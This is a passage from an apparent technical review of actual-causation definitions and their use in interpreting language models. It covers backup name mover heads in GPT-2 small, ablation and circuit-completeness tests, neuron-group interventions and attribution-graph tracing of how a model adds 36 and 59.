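For the primary head, the witness is BA. Changing PA does not change BA, so we may set BA to 0. With PA and BA both at 0, neither head writes and N falls to 0, while changing only one of them leaves N at 1. The path runs from PA through PW to N, and PW changes from 1 to 0 and is a cause of N by the same reasoning. To check asymmetry, suppose PA had been 0 from the start and the backup had written the name. Setting PA to 1 would make the primary write, so N would be 1 whatever BA was. N therefore could not depend on PA = 0, and the primary head is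 a cause.

The backup passes the dependence condition if PW is set to 0 as its witness. It fails the production condition because the only path from BA to N runs through BW, which was 0 on the actual run and stays 0 after the change. The switch fails the dependence condition because changing S changes both C1 and C2, so neither can be a witness, and N stays at 1. When two heads both write, each is a cause, with the other set to 0 as its witness.

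Allowing witnesses to take values they did not have can cause events to be wrongly counted as causes, and the rule against a smaller change is meant to prevent this. In one standard example, A loads a gun for B, who never fires it, while C shoots the prisoner with his own gun. The original Halpern-Pearl definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because the loading would have made a difference if B had fired and C had not. Lee and Bareinboim exclude it because the prisoner would have survived if C had not shot, even if A had still loaded the gun.

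The table lists the verdicts that Lee and Bareinboim derive. Its preemption case uses the equations used here for the primary and backup heads. The table also includes Beckers's 2025 extension of his approach to models that involve chance.

| Definition | Switch | Preempting cause | Each overdetermining cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual judgement | not a cause | cause | cause |
| Halpern-Pearl, modified | cause | cause | part of a joint cause |
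| Beckers and Vennekens | not a cause | not a cause | cause |
| Counterfactual NESS | cause | cause | cause |
| Beckers's version with chance | cause | cause | cause |
| Lee and Bareinboim | not a cause | cause | cause |

Despite its name, productive actual causation includes cases that Hall would class as dependence without production. Lee and Bareinboim show that, under this definition, an escort's shot like Billy's is a cause of the bombing, and a gardener's failure to water a plant is a cause of its death. A component that passes the test may therefore have supplied the signal, or may only have kept something else from blocking it.

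The definition does distinguish self-repair from erasure, which had the same total and direct effects in the first section. Let x be 3 and add a variable for whether the later component is available. Under self-repair, removing either x or the later component alone leaves the output at 3, but removing both takes it to 0, so x is a cause of the output. Under erasure, the output starts at 0 and stays there when both are removed, so x is not a cause. By Halpern's modified definition, x is a cause in both cases, because holding the eraser at −3 while removing x takes the output from 0 to −3.

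### Causation as actual production

Andreas and Günther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, reach similar verdicts without first supposing that the cause is absent. They keep all the equations but remove facts about what happened until the remaining facts no longer settle whether the outcome occurs. They then put the candidate cause back and check whether the outcome follows. The outcome must still follow whichever actual facts the analyst imposes, so that a cause cannot work through events that never happened. They call this kind of causation "actual production".

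For the two heads, we can keep only the fact that the backup did not write. This leaves N open, since the primary may or may not have written. Adding PA = 1 guarantees that N = 1. Adding BA = 1 does not, because the backup could promote the name only by writing, which it did not do. In the simple switch, the equations guarantee the outcome, so removing facts cannot leave it open, and S is not a cause.

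Their first version fails on a more realistic switch, where each track must also work. They therefore add a condition, weak difference-making, which rules out a candidate if its absence would have brought about the same effect in the same sense. The primary head still meets this condition. Lee and Bareinboim say that, to their knowledge, their own definition is the first in the standard framework to handle switches, preemption and overdetermination correctly, but Andreas and Günther had already reported the same verdicts on all three.

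### Which variables the model includes

The most important of Lee and Bareinboim's results for networks is about the model rather than the definition. Suppose an analyst leaves out the heads' separate outputs and writes

N = P or (B and not P)

where P means that the primary head writes and B that the backup is available. If B is always 1, this reduces to N = P or not P. A switch with its two intermediate variables left out has the same equation. Any definition that excludes the switch must then exclude the primary head as well, since nothing in the equation tells them apart. Lee and Bareinboim conclude that distinguishing preemption from a switch is a question of modelling, and that intermediate variables restore the expected verdict.

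Applying their definition to four versions of the case shows what each variable contributes:

| Variables besides N | Equations | Primary head | Backup head |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | N = P or not P | not a cause | not in the model |
| P, B | N = P or (B and not P) | cause | cause |
| PA, PW, BW | PW = PA; BW = not PW; N = PW or BW | not a cause | availability not in the model |
| PA, BA, PW, BW | the full model | cause | not a cause |

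The primary head becomes a cause only when the backup's availability can vary, because that gives the test a witness. Separate outputs are not enough, since the third version has them and its equations are still those of the switch. They matter for the backup because they show that it never wrote. Without them, "P or (B and not P)" is logically the same as "P or B", and the case looks like overdetermination.

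A causal model of a network can reasonably include an availability variable for every head, since an experimenter can ablate any of them. With these variables included, the primary head is still a cause by Lee and Bareinboim's definition, and a signal that selects between two heads is still not one. Ablation also distinguishes the two structures. If the backup is inactive because it reads what the primary wrote, removing the primary activates it. If an earlier signal has turned one head on and the other off, removing the active head leaves the other inactive, so neither writes the name.

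A test's result also depends on how the outcome is described. Lee and Bareinboim give the example of a file server that receives requests from Alice and Bob and keeps only the first file. If the outcome is "Alice's file is there", it depends on Alice's request. If the outcome is "some file is there", the two requests overdetermine it. Similarly, the exact logits may depend on the primary head even when the top-ranked name does not, because the backup is unlikely to write an identical vector. But with such a fine-grained outcome, every head that slightly changes a logit counts as a cause. Lee and Bareinboim answer that the question being asked determines how detailed the outcome should be. If someone asks why the model chose "Anna" over "Tom", small differences in the logits that leave that choice unchanged are irrelevant.

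Verdicts also do not always settle as a model becomes more detailed. Halpern proved in 2016 that, under the Halpern-Pearl definition, adding variables can make an existing variable alternate endlessly between being a cause and not being one, even if the relations among the existing variables stay the same. Lee and Bareinboim prove that this particular alternation cannot occur under their definition, but they leave open whether adding variables can still change some verdicts. This matters in practice for transformers, because an analyst can always divide an MLP layer into neurons or a head into smaller parts.

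### Continuous activations

In the head model, a head either writes or does not, but real heads add vectors of any size. Without further restrictions, this makes several of the tests too easy to pass. Halpern's definition depends on whether some other value of the candidate would change the outcome. Almost any head has such a value, since a large enough vector pointing towards "Tom" would change the answer from "Anna" to "Tom". The NESS test has a similar problem. If the logit difference is a sum of terms that can each take any value, a set of terms guarantees a positive total only if it includes all of them. Every term, including those that lowered the score, is then a necessary element of that set.

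To avoid this, the analyst has to limit the alternatives, for example to a head's actual output and its average output, and choose a threshold for the outcome. The resulting causal claim is relative to a baseline, as with any ablation.

### The cost of finding actual causes

Even with binary variables, the search takes a lot of computation because it must consider many combinations of candidates and witnesses. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025) note in *Searching for Actual Causes* that identifying causes by the Halpern-Pearl definition is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

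Lee and Bareinboim's algorithm saves work by considering only witnesses that can affect the path under test. Its running time grows with the square of the number of variables if the number of inputs to each variable and the length of the longest path stay fixed. They tested it on random binary models with up to 20 variables. When no variable had more than three inputs, the median time at 20 variables was under a second, while their implementations of the earlier definitions exceeded a ten-second limit beyond about 12 variables. The advantage shrank as the number of inputs per variable grew.

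These conditions are hard to check in transformers. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often study, has 144 heads in 12 layers of 12. A head in the last layer can read the output of all 132 heads in earlier layers. Even at a single token position, and ignoring the MLPs, a head in the first layer can reach the output along 13¹¹ paths, or about 1.8 trillion. If each of the other 143 heads could be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, there would be more than 10⁶⁸ possible witnesses to check. For now, exact tests are realistic only for a few heads that other experiments have already singled out.

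Reyd and colleagues use an approximate method, a beam search that extends only the most promising interventions at each step. It needs a way to run the system under an intervention and a score for how close the outcome is to failing, but no equations. A language model can be run under interventions, and the logit difference could serve as the score. A second algorithm works backwards from the outcome, looking for causes among its immediate inputs and then among the inputs of those causes. Reyd and colleagues prove that the exact version of this algorithm finds all the causes and no others. But the computation it needs depends on how many inputs each variable has, so it would save less in a transformer than in a sparse graph. Their algorithms also assume discrete values.

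Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, compute causes of neural network predictions, but the causes are input features. In their running example, a network rates a loan applicant as high risk. A causal model links yes-or-no features such as income, expenses and cashflow, and the network is a fixed function of them. High expenses are one cause of the rating. Negative cashflow is another, if the applicant's lack of unsecured exposure is held at its actual value.

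Their algorithm rules out whole groups of witness sets at once by calculating bounds on the network's output. It found every minimal cause in all runs with up to 28 features, within three minutes per run, and failed on all runs with 34. With 10 features, enlarging the network from 96 to 8,160 hidden units barely changed the running time. The algorithm must calculate bounds through every layer, but it branches only over the features. Of the 115 completed runs, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, so a method that stops at the first cause would often miss others. Strobel and colleagues leave continuous variables for future work, because there would no longer be a finite list of assignments to search.

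Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. Halpern checks whether any witness set reveals a dependence, while they sample witness sets and average the results. In one of their examples, a bank rejects every woman outright and checks credit only for men. Alice, who has bad credit, is turned down. If nothing is held fixed, her credit scores 0.240 as a cause and her gender 0.210. Holding fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check reverses the order, with credit at 0.199 and gender at 0.263. The credit check is the silent backup in this example, and gender correctly ranks above credit only when the check is held inactive.

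With an hour of computing time per problem size, exact enumeration could handle about 17 variables, while sampling could handle between 73 and 145. The upper figure is close to the number of attention heads in GPT-2 small, but the rate of correct attributions stayed above 0.85 only up to about 60 variables. The method also handles continuous outcomes. In a simulated epidemic with two interacting policies, it assigned lockdown roughly twice as much responsibility as masking, whereas a simple test of dependence could not distinguish between them.

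Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can miss a dependence that only a few witness sets reveal. Heavy redundancy creates such dependences. Suppose a head has ten backups, any one of which would replace it. Only a witness set that holds all ten silent will show that the head mattered. If each backup has an even chance of being in the set, about one sample in a thousand will include all ten.

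## What removing heads and neurons shows

Exact tests for actual causes need too many runs to cover a whole language model, so researchers usually remove one or more components and measure how the output changes. *Interpretability in the Wild*, an early study of GPT-2 small, shows how much this method can find and how redundancy complicates the results. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how the model completes a sentence that begins with Mary and John going to a store and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the likely wrong answer is "John", the subject. They built thousands of such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On average, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other name's, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

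One way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out something like this procedure. They called these heads and the connections between them a circuit, meaning a part of the network responsible for some behaviour.

To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences from the same template that contained three unrelated names. The average preserves the information that a name belongs in the gap, but not which name. Replacing outputs with zeros had given them noisy results.

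### The heads that find the name

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching, which replaces a head's signal only along chosen connections. Three heads had large positive direct effects on the logit difference. At the last token, these "name movers" place an average of 0.59 of their attention weight on the correct name, and they copy whatever name they attend to. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues applied each head's fixed matrix to the vectors of many names. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

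Without input from other heads, the name movers would also copy "John". Four "S-inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8, where S stands for the subject, reduce the weight that the name movers give to "John". They read from the second "John" and pass on both which name is repeated and where it first occurred. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these four heads with outputs from sentences where both pieces of information pointed to the other name, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary". Nine heads in earlier layers detect the repetition and supply the S-inhibition heads with this information.

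Two other heads, the "negative name movers", also attend to the names but write in the opposite direction, so they lower the score of "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculate that the heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Without both heads, the circuit's logit difference was 4.07, higher than the full model's.

### Removing the name movers

The name movers had the largest positive direct effects, but when Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then measured direct effects again with the name movers still missing, and found that heads that had previously contributed a little were now the main contributors. From these they selected eight that had an effect above 2% and belonged to no other group, a choice they describe as arbitrary, and named them "backup name movers".

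The eight backups account for only part of the recovery. The negative name movers also lowered the score of "Mary" less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, began to raise the logit difference. Some of the S-inhibition heads had positive direct effects too.

Two of the eight heads cannot respond to the loss of the name movers, despite the name "backup", because of the order of the layers. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, and layers are numbered from 0 to 11.

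| Type of head | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9 | 10.0 | none |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7 | 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 | 11.2, 11.9 |
| Negative name movers | none | 10.7 | 11.10 |

Heads 9.0 and 9.7 run in parallel with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and before the third, 10.0. They receive the same input whether or not the name movers are present, so they write the same vectors. Their measured effect on the logits can still change, because the later MLPs and the final normalisation respond to the altered stream. Head 9.0 behaves much like a name mover, so it was probably already promoting "Mary" in the intact model. The four backups in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 but not of 10.0, and only 11.2 and 11.9 can respond to the loss of all three.

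The backups also behave differently from one another while the name movers are present. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 resemble name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 give equal weight to both names and copy both, and 11.2 favours "John". Head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes negatively, which would help "Mary" by lowering the score of "John".

The effect of removing a head also depends on which other heads are already missing. In one series of tests on the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues removed heads 9.9 and 10.0, which left a logit difference of 1.91. Removing 9.6, the only remaining name mover, then raised it to 2.11. Head 9.6 would seem to work against the right answer if judged by this step alone.

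Wang and colleagues suggest that the compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this. Later experiments found compensation in other models.

### What a null result can establish

If removing one component leaves the output unchanged, the output does not depend on that component for the texts tested and the replacement used. Someone who hopes to stop a behaviour by disabling a single head, for example, learns from such a result that this will not work.

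A component may have contributed even if removing it has little average effect, because preemption, overdetermination and erasure can all hide a contribution. Its effect may also be positive on some texts and negative on others, with an average near zero. The same caution applies to sets of components. Removing the three name mover heads together reduces the preference for "Mary" by 5%, so the preference hardly depends on them as a group, but this doesn't show how much of it they supplied when they were present.

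In the same study, removing MLP layers one at a time understated how much the later layers matter together. Removing any one layer after the first made little difference to the task, but removing all eleven of them brought the logit difference down to −1.1, about as low as removing the first layer alone.

The joint removal shows that the answer depends on the eleven layers as a set, but not why. Some of the layers may be able to replace one another, or each may make a small contribution, so that the losses add up. Or the later heads may work badly on a residual stream that lacks so much of its usual content, in which case many other tasks would fail too. Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads and left the role of the MLPs to future work.

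### Is the circuit complete?

A common way to test a proposed circuit is to remove everything outside it and see whether the circuit still does the task. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if its average logit difference is close to the full model's. The gap was 0.46 for their 26-head circuit. It was only 0.1 for a simpler circuit that left out 13 of these heads, including all the backup and negative name movers, so the simpler circuit looks slightly better by this measure.

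They use a small example to show what the measure misses. Suppose a model contains two identical, separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, and gives the right answer if either does, as in a logical OR. C₁ alone matches the model's performance, but an account that mentions only C₁ leaves out half of what the model does.

They therefore added a test of completeness. The circuit should match the full model even after the experimenter removes the same components from both. For any set K of components in the circuit, the incompleteness score is

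|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

and it should be small for every K. In the example, let K be all of C₁. The circuit then has nothing left, while the model still answers correctly through C₂. The large score reveals that something is missing.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. When they chose sets at random, or removed one whole type of head at a time, the scores were small. They then built sets one head at a time, each time adding whichever of a few randomly chosen heads made the most difference when removed. Some of these sets scored as high as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One set they list combines two name movers, two heads that detect repetition and a head that passes on information about the previous token. The high scores showed that the circuit was incomplete, but Wang and colleagues could not say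 what such mixed sets have in common, so they could not identify what was missing.

Wang and colleagues define a complete circuit as one that contains all the components the model uses for the task. But their test compares what the circuit and the model do after a removal. In the OR example, the model uses both circuits on every run. If C₂ instead stayed inactive until C₁ failed, the incompleteness score would be just as large, even though C₂ would do nothing on the intact run. A high score shows that something outside the proposed circuit can perform part of the task, but not whether it normally does.

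### Groups of neurons

Each MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, and a single neuron seldom determines an answer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to that fact. An experimenter can nevertheless remove most of a model's neurons on any one token with little increase in error by choosing the least active ones. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, zeroed as many neurons as possible while letting the model's average prediction error rise by no more than 2.9%. The smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token. The largest had to keep 21.5%, which was still about twenty times as many neurons.

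To explain a particular answer, researchers intervene on selected groups of components. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about a hundred neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, argues that people can understand most neurons in modern models directly. In one example, Goodfire removed a much smaller group of neurons from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The model was answering a riddle about the film *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar", the villain. When Goodfire removed 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When Goodfire instead removed 18 random neurons from the same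 layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

The random control shows that the answer depends on this particular group. But as Yavuz (2026) points out in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, it does not show whether all 18 neurons were needed, or whether a different group would have had the same effect. The essay also does not report what Goodfire replaced the removed activations with.

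Yavuz examined these questions in smaller models with groups of 12 neurons, chosen for their effect on the answer. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one. All the interventions took place at the last token of the question.

### A group that passes the usual checks

In Yavuz's first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two capital cities, labelled A and B. The margin is the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the other. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of the selected neurons were almost perfectly additive, and zeroing the same 12 lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

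Zeroing the neurons removed a constant signal that the model relies on to answer in this format, so by these standards the group looks like part of the mechanism for recalling capitals. There was no sign that the signal contained anything about a particular city. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, and when Yavuz replaced those activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin did not change.

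Both results are correct because the size of the margin depends on these neurons being active, but not on how their activity varies between capital questions. Comparing the group with random neurons could not have revealed this, since either replacement has little effect when applied to random neurons.

### Several ways to change an answer

The second experiment used questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model has to identify Simba along the way. For each question, Yavuz recorded the activations of 12 neurons on a simpler question, who the main character is, and inserted them while the model answered the full question. In the table, an answer "flips" if the intermediate name, here "Simba", now scores higher than the correct answer.

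| Model | Questions tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Fewest neurons that flip the Lion King answer | Flipped questions with two separate flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 of 8 |

Removing random groups of 12 neurons never flipped an answer. Removing the whole selected group was rarely necessary, and for some questions removing a single neuron was enough. The last column gives the number of questions for which two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer.

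The answer "Scar" depends on both groups, because changing either one is enough to lose it. If "Scar" had been overdetermined, with each group sufficient to produce it, changing only one group would have left it in place. The shift to "Simba" can be produced in several ways, each sufficient on its own.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that changing any one of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5, and that the effects add up. If the margin is 2, changing any five neurons will flip the answer, and 12 neurons contain two separate groups of five. If the margin is 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. Whether a group seems unique therefore depends on the model's initial margin. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Separate subsets that could each flip the answer existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below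 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, so this finding is only suggestive.

The neurons were fairly specific to their own question. Replacing their activations typically lowered the margin on that question by more than 150%, which reversed it. On other questions, replacing them with activations from the matching simpler question lowered the margin by 9% to 18%. But inserting activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the margin, so part of the effect comes from disrupting "Scar" and does not depend on information about Simba.

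Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, so these results are not direct evidence about them. Both criteria Yavuz used to choose the 12 neurons favour neurons that make a difference individually. A redundant neuron, whose function another would fully take over, makes almost no difference on its own, so it would probably not be among the 12.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Yavuz looked for alternatives within one group, while Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for them in entire networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They listed every possible circuit, ran each without the rest of the network, and found that 85 computed XOR without error. On average, they found 535.8 consistent ways to read the neurons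 of each of these circuits as logic gates.

Larger networks had more explanations of this kind, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why it would.

Running a circuit in isolation tests whether it is sufficient. The full network contains all these circuits at once, many of them overlapping, and it runs only once on each input. Each of the 85 circuits would give the right output alone, but we can't infer from this which connections produced the output in the full network. The existence of several sufficient circuits is also a problem for Hall's approach to production, which starts from cases where only one minimal set of events is sufficient for the effect.

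Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found something similar in five Pythia models, a family of language models built for research. The models had to copy a sequence, for example by predicting D after seeing "A B C D" and later "A B C". The researchers varied how common the tokens were in the training data and used an automated method to extract 75 circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and differed in structure. Yet circuits found with one kind of token worked about equally well with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

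Even repeated extractions under the same conditions gave different circuits, probably because of how the method works. It goes through the connections and deletes those whose removal has little effect. If two connections can carry the same signal, it can delete whichever it tests first, because the other makes up for the loss. It then keeps the other, since removing that one would now have a large effect. Small differences in the data can determine which of the two it keeps, and the deleted connection may have carried just as much of the signal in the intact model.

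To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules that used different components. The tests detected differences in both structure and function in six of these models. Their main result does not rule out very small differences in function, or differences at the level of token positions or of features within a component.

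A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how the experimenter evaluates it. Experimenters often keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections the method rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### The cost of removing more at once

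Removing several components together can reveal dependences that don't show up when they are removed one at a time, as it did for the MLP layers. But the number of possible sets grows quickly with their size. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and almost half a million groups of three.

Removing every possible set of components would still not settle which ones produced the answer. If either of two heads is enough for the right answer, removing both loses it whether both were active (overdetermination) or one was only a backup (preemption), so joint removals cannot distinguish these cases either.

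Larger removals also make the network less like the one under study. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the indirect object circuit on sentences where it should fail. They added remarks such as "Mary was happy", so that both names were repeated and discarding repeated names would leave no answer. The table gives the logit differences.

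| Sentences | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.118 | 2.722 |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.227 | 3.174 |

As expected, the full model did much worse on the altered sentences. The circuit did only a little worse when "Mary" occurred twice, and no worse when it occurred three times. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the removal itself. Like Wang and colleagues, they had isolated the circuit by averaging out every path outside it, so information from only the second "John" could reach the heads that detect repetition. In the full model, those heads can also respond to the repeated "Mary". In the isolated circuit, they always point to "John", so the later heads suppress "John" and the circuit reaches the right answer by a mechanism the full model does not use.

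*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general form of this problem. Suppose the activations of two neurons, plotted as a point, never fall outside a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur naturally. An experimenter who combines the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gets (1, 1), which never occurs naturally because it lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that such swaps will eventually produce unnatural combinations unless the natural activations fill a rectangular box aligned with the neurons. They also found that three popular intervention methods produced unnatural activations in practice, though they did not test the removal of whole heads.

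An unnatural activation does not change the output if later layers are insensitive to the direction in which it is unusual. But suppose a later neuron fires only when the two values add up to more than 1.5. Inside the circle their sum never exceeds about 1.41, so this neuron is normally inactive. At (1, 1) it fires, and the experiment activates a pathway that plays no part in the network's ordinary behaviour. The output may still change as the experimenter predicted, which would seem to confirm a false account of the mechanism. Grant and colleagues propose a training method that keeps interventions closer to natural activations, and present it as a first step.

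The same concern applies to the backup name movers. An average of many vectors may not resemble any of them, and even a realistic replacement for a head's output can form an unusual combination with the rest of the stream. The removal experiment shows what the later heads do when they receive the altered stream. To find out whether they ever do the same on ordinary text, we would need examples in which the name movers fail without intervention.

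## What tracing contributions and paths shows

An ablation experiment measures how a network behaves after something has changed, while tracing follows the signals that led to the output in a run that actually took place. Tracing methods differ in how much they interfere with the network. The least invasive only rearrange numbers the model has already computed. Others swap part of the model for an approximation, or replace chosen signals and run the model again.

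### Splitting up the final score

The least invasive method uses the sum from the first section, in which every component adds one term to a logit. For "Mary" against "John", the terms are

contribution of c = (1/σ) × (output of c) · (direction of "Mary" − direction of "John")

and together they add up to the logit difference. All the numbers come from a single run, with σ at its actual value. The signal is only the part of a component's vector that favours one name over the other.

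This calculation can distinguish a working head from an idle backup. In the invented example from the first section, head A scores 3 and head B scores 0. But B's score doesn't show that it is a backup, since a head unrelated to the task would also score 0.

Erasure is harder to recognise. Suppose one component adds 3 and a later one subtracts 3. McGrath and colleagues report that some late MLP layers tend to act like the second component. The list of contributions shows both terms, but not whether the second component responded to the first or would have subtracted 3 anyway.

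An analyst can trace a contribution one step further back without rerunning the model. A head's output is a weighted sum over token positions, so its term splits into one part per position. The split shows how much of a name mover's contribution came from the position of "Mary". To find out how the information got to that position, the analyst has to repeat the split in earlier layers.

### Following the largest contributions backwards

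Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, automate this. Their algorithm starts from the final vector at the last token position, keeps every incoming connection whose importance exceeds a threshold, and then does the same for the vectors at the other end of those connections. If a vector y is the sum of z₁, z₂ and so on, the importance of one term is its share of the total proximity:

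importance(zⱼ, y) = proximity(zⱼ, y) / Σₖ proximity(zₖ, y)

proximity(zⱼ, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖zⱼ − y‖, 0)

Here ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The signal is therefore whatever makes up most of the next vector, whether or not it favours the right answer. The method treats attention weights as constants and each MLP as a single block.

On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the resulting routes consist largely of heads that Wang and colleagues had already found by patching. They also include several heads outside that circuit that are active on almost every sentence. These heads disappear when Ferrando and Voita subtract the results for sentences with three different names, because they are just as active on those sentences. The routes include everything that contributed substantially to the prediction, whereas patching finds what distinguishes the prediction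 from a chosen contrast. Finding the routes for 50 examples took 5 seconds, compared with a published figure of 8 minutes for an automated patching method.

Ferrando and Voita also argue that patching is fragile. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. If the contrasting sentences start from a year ending in 01, the same heads matter in both sets of sentences, because the model must still choose a higher number. If they start from a year ending in 00, the heads that handle "greater than" become less important. One could also say that the two contrasts test different things, as different ablations do.

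A head counts as active on a prediction if at least one of its connections passes the threshold. By this standard, a silent backup head is inactive, and a head can be active on one text and inactive on another. In Meta's Llama 2, the most important heads for addition are among the least important on general text.

The method compares each term only with the next sum, so it can give misleading results when a later layer erases an earlier contribution. Suppose the stream is (4, 0) and a head adds (0, 2), making (4, 2). The head's importance at that step is 1/3. A later MLP adds (0, −2), which returns the stream to (4, 0). At this step the formula gives the stream an importance of 1 and the MLP an importance of 0. The route therefore leaves out the MLP and runs back through the stream to the head, whose contribution the MLP erased.

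### Replacing the MLPs with readable features

Each neuron in an MLP applies a non-linear function to all of its inputs together, so the MLP's output is not a sum of separate effects of its inputs. Single neurons also often respond to several unrelated concepts. A transcoder addresses both problems. It is a separately trained network that reads an MLP's input and predicts its output using a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Like a neuron, each feature has an input pattern and an output vector, but people can more often say what a feature responds to. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to study the "greater than" task in GPT-2 small.

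At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built graphs of whole computations with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. If a(k) stands for the feature activations at layer k, and D(k→l) for the matrix that converts them into output at layer l, the predicted MLP output is

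m̂(l) = Σ D(k→l) a(k), summed over all layers k up to l

For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then build a "local replacement model". They substitute the features for the MLPs and add back the difference between the real and predicted outputs as a constant error term. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation at their actual values. This model reproduces the original output exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that it does so only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

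With all this frozen, every influence of one feature on another is linear. The graph has a node for each active feature, input token, error term and likely output token. The edge from feature s to a later node t has the weight

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s → t) adds up all the direct routes from s to t through attention heads and the residual stream. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold that decides whether it is active.

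In this method, the signal is the activity of features, and attention heads appear only inside the edges. If two heads carry the same information between two features, the graph as usually drawn shows a single edge and does not separate their contributions. Because the edge is a sum over routes, an analyst could split it by head, and a head that carried nothing would have a term near zero.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

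One of the published graphs shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, answers "calc: 36+59=". Ameisen and colleagues grouped related features by hand and found several parallel pathways. On one, features for the final digits 6 and 9 feed a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. That feature feeds features for sums ending in 5. Other pathways estimate the size of the result, and one group of features responds to sums near 92. Together, the pathways activate features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer "95".

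To check the graph, Ameisen and colleagues changed each group's activations to the negative of their normal values and ran the original model, with its attention weights still frozen. Reversing the features for the 6 suppressed the final-digit pathway and left the estimate of size mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the right first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. They warn against reading too much into the match with 9 + 9, because reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, while 6 + 6 would end in 2. Reversing the features for approximate size disrupted the size pathway but did not change the final digit.

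Each pathway supplies part of the answer, and the interventions show that the model uses both parts, so neither pathway is a backup for the other. However, the experiments are a weaker check on the graph's details than they may appear. If the graph has an edge from one feature to another, reversing the first is almost certain to change the second, because the edge describes a fixed linear connection. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the real test is whether the effects beyond the second feature match the graph's predictions. They also typically tried several ranges of layers for an intervention and used the one with the largest effect.

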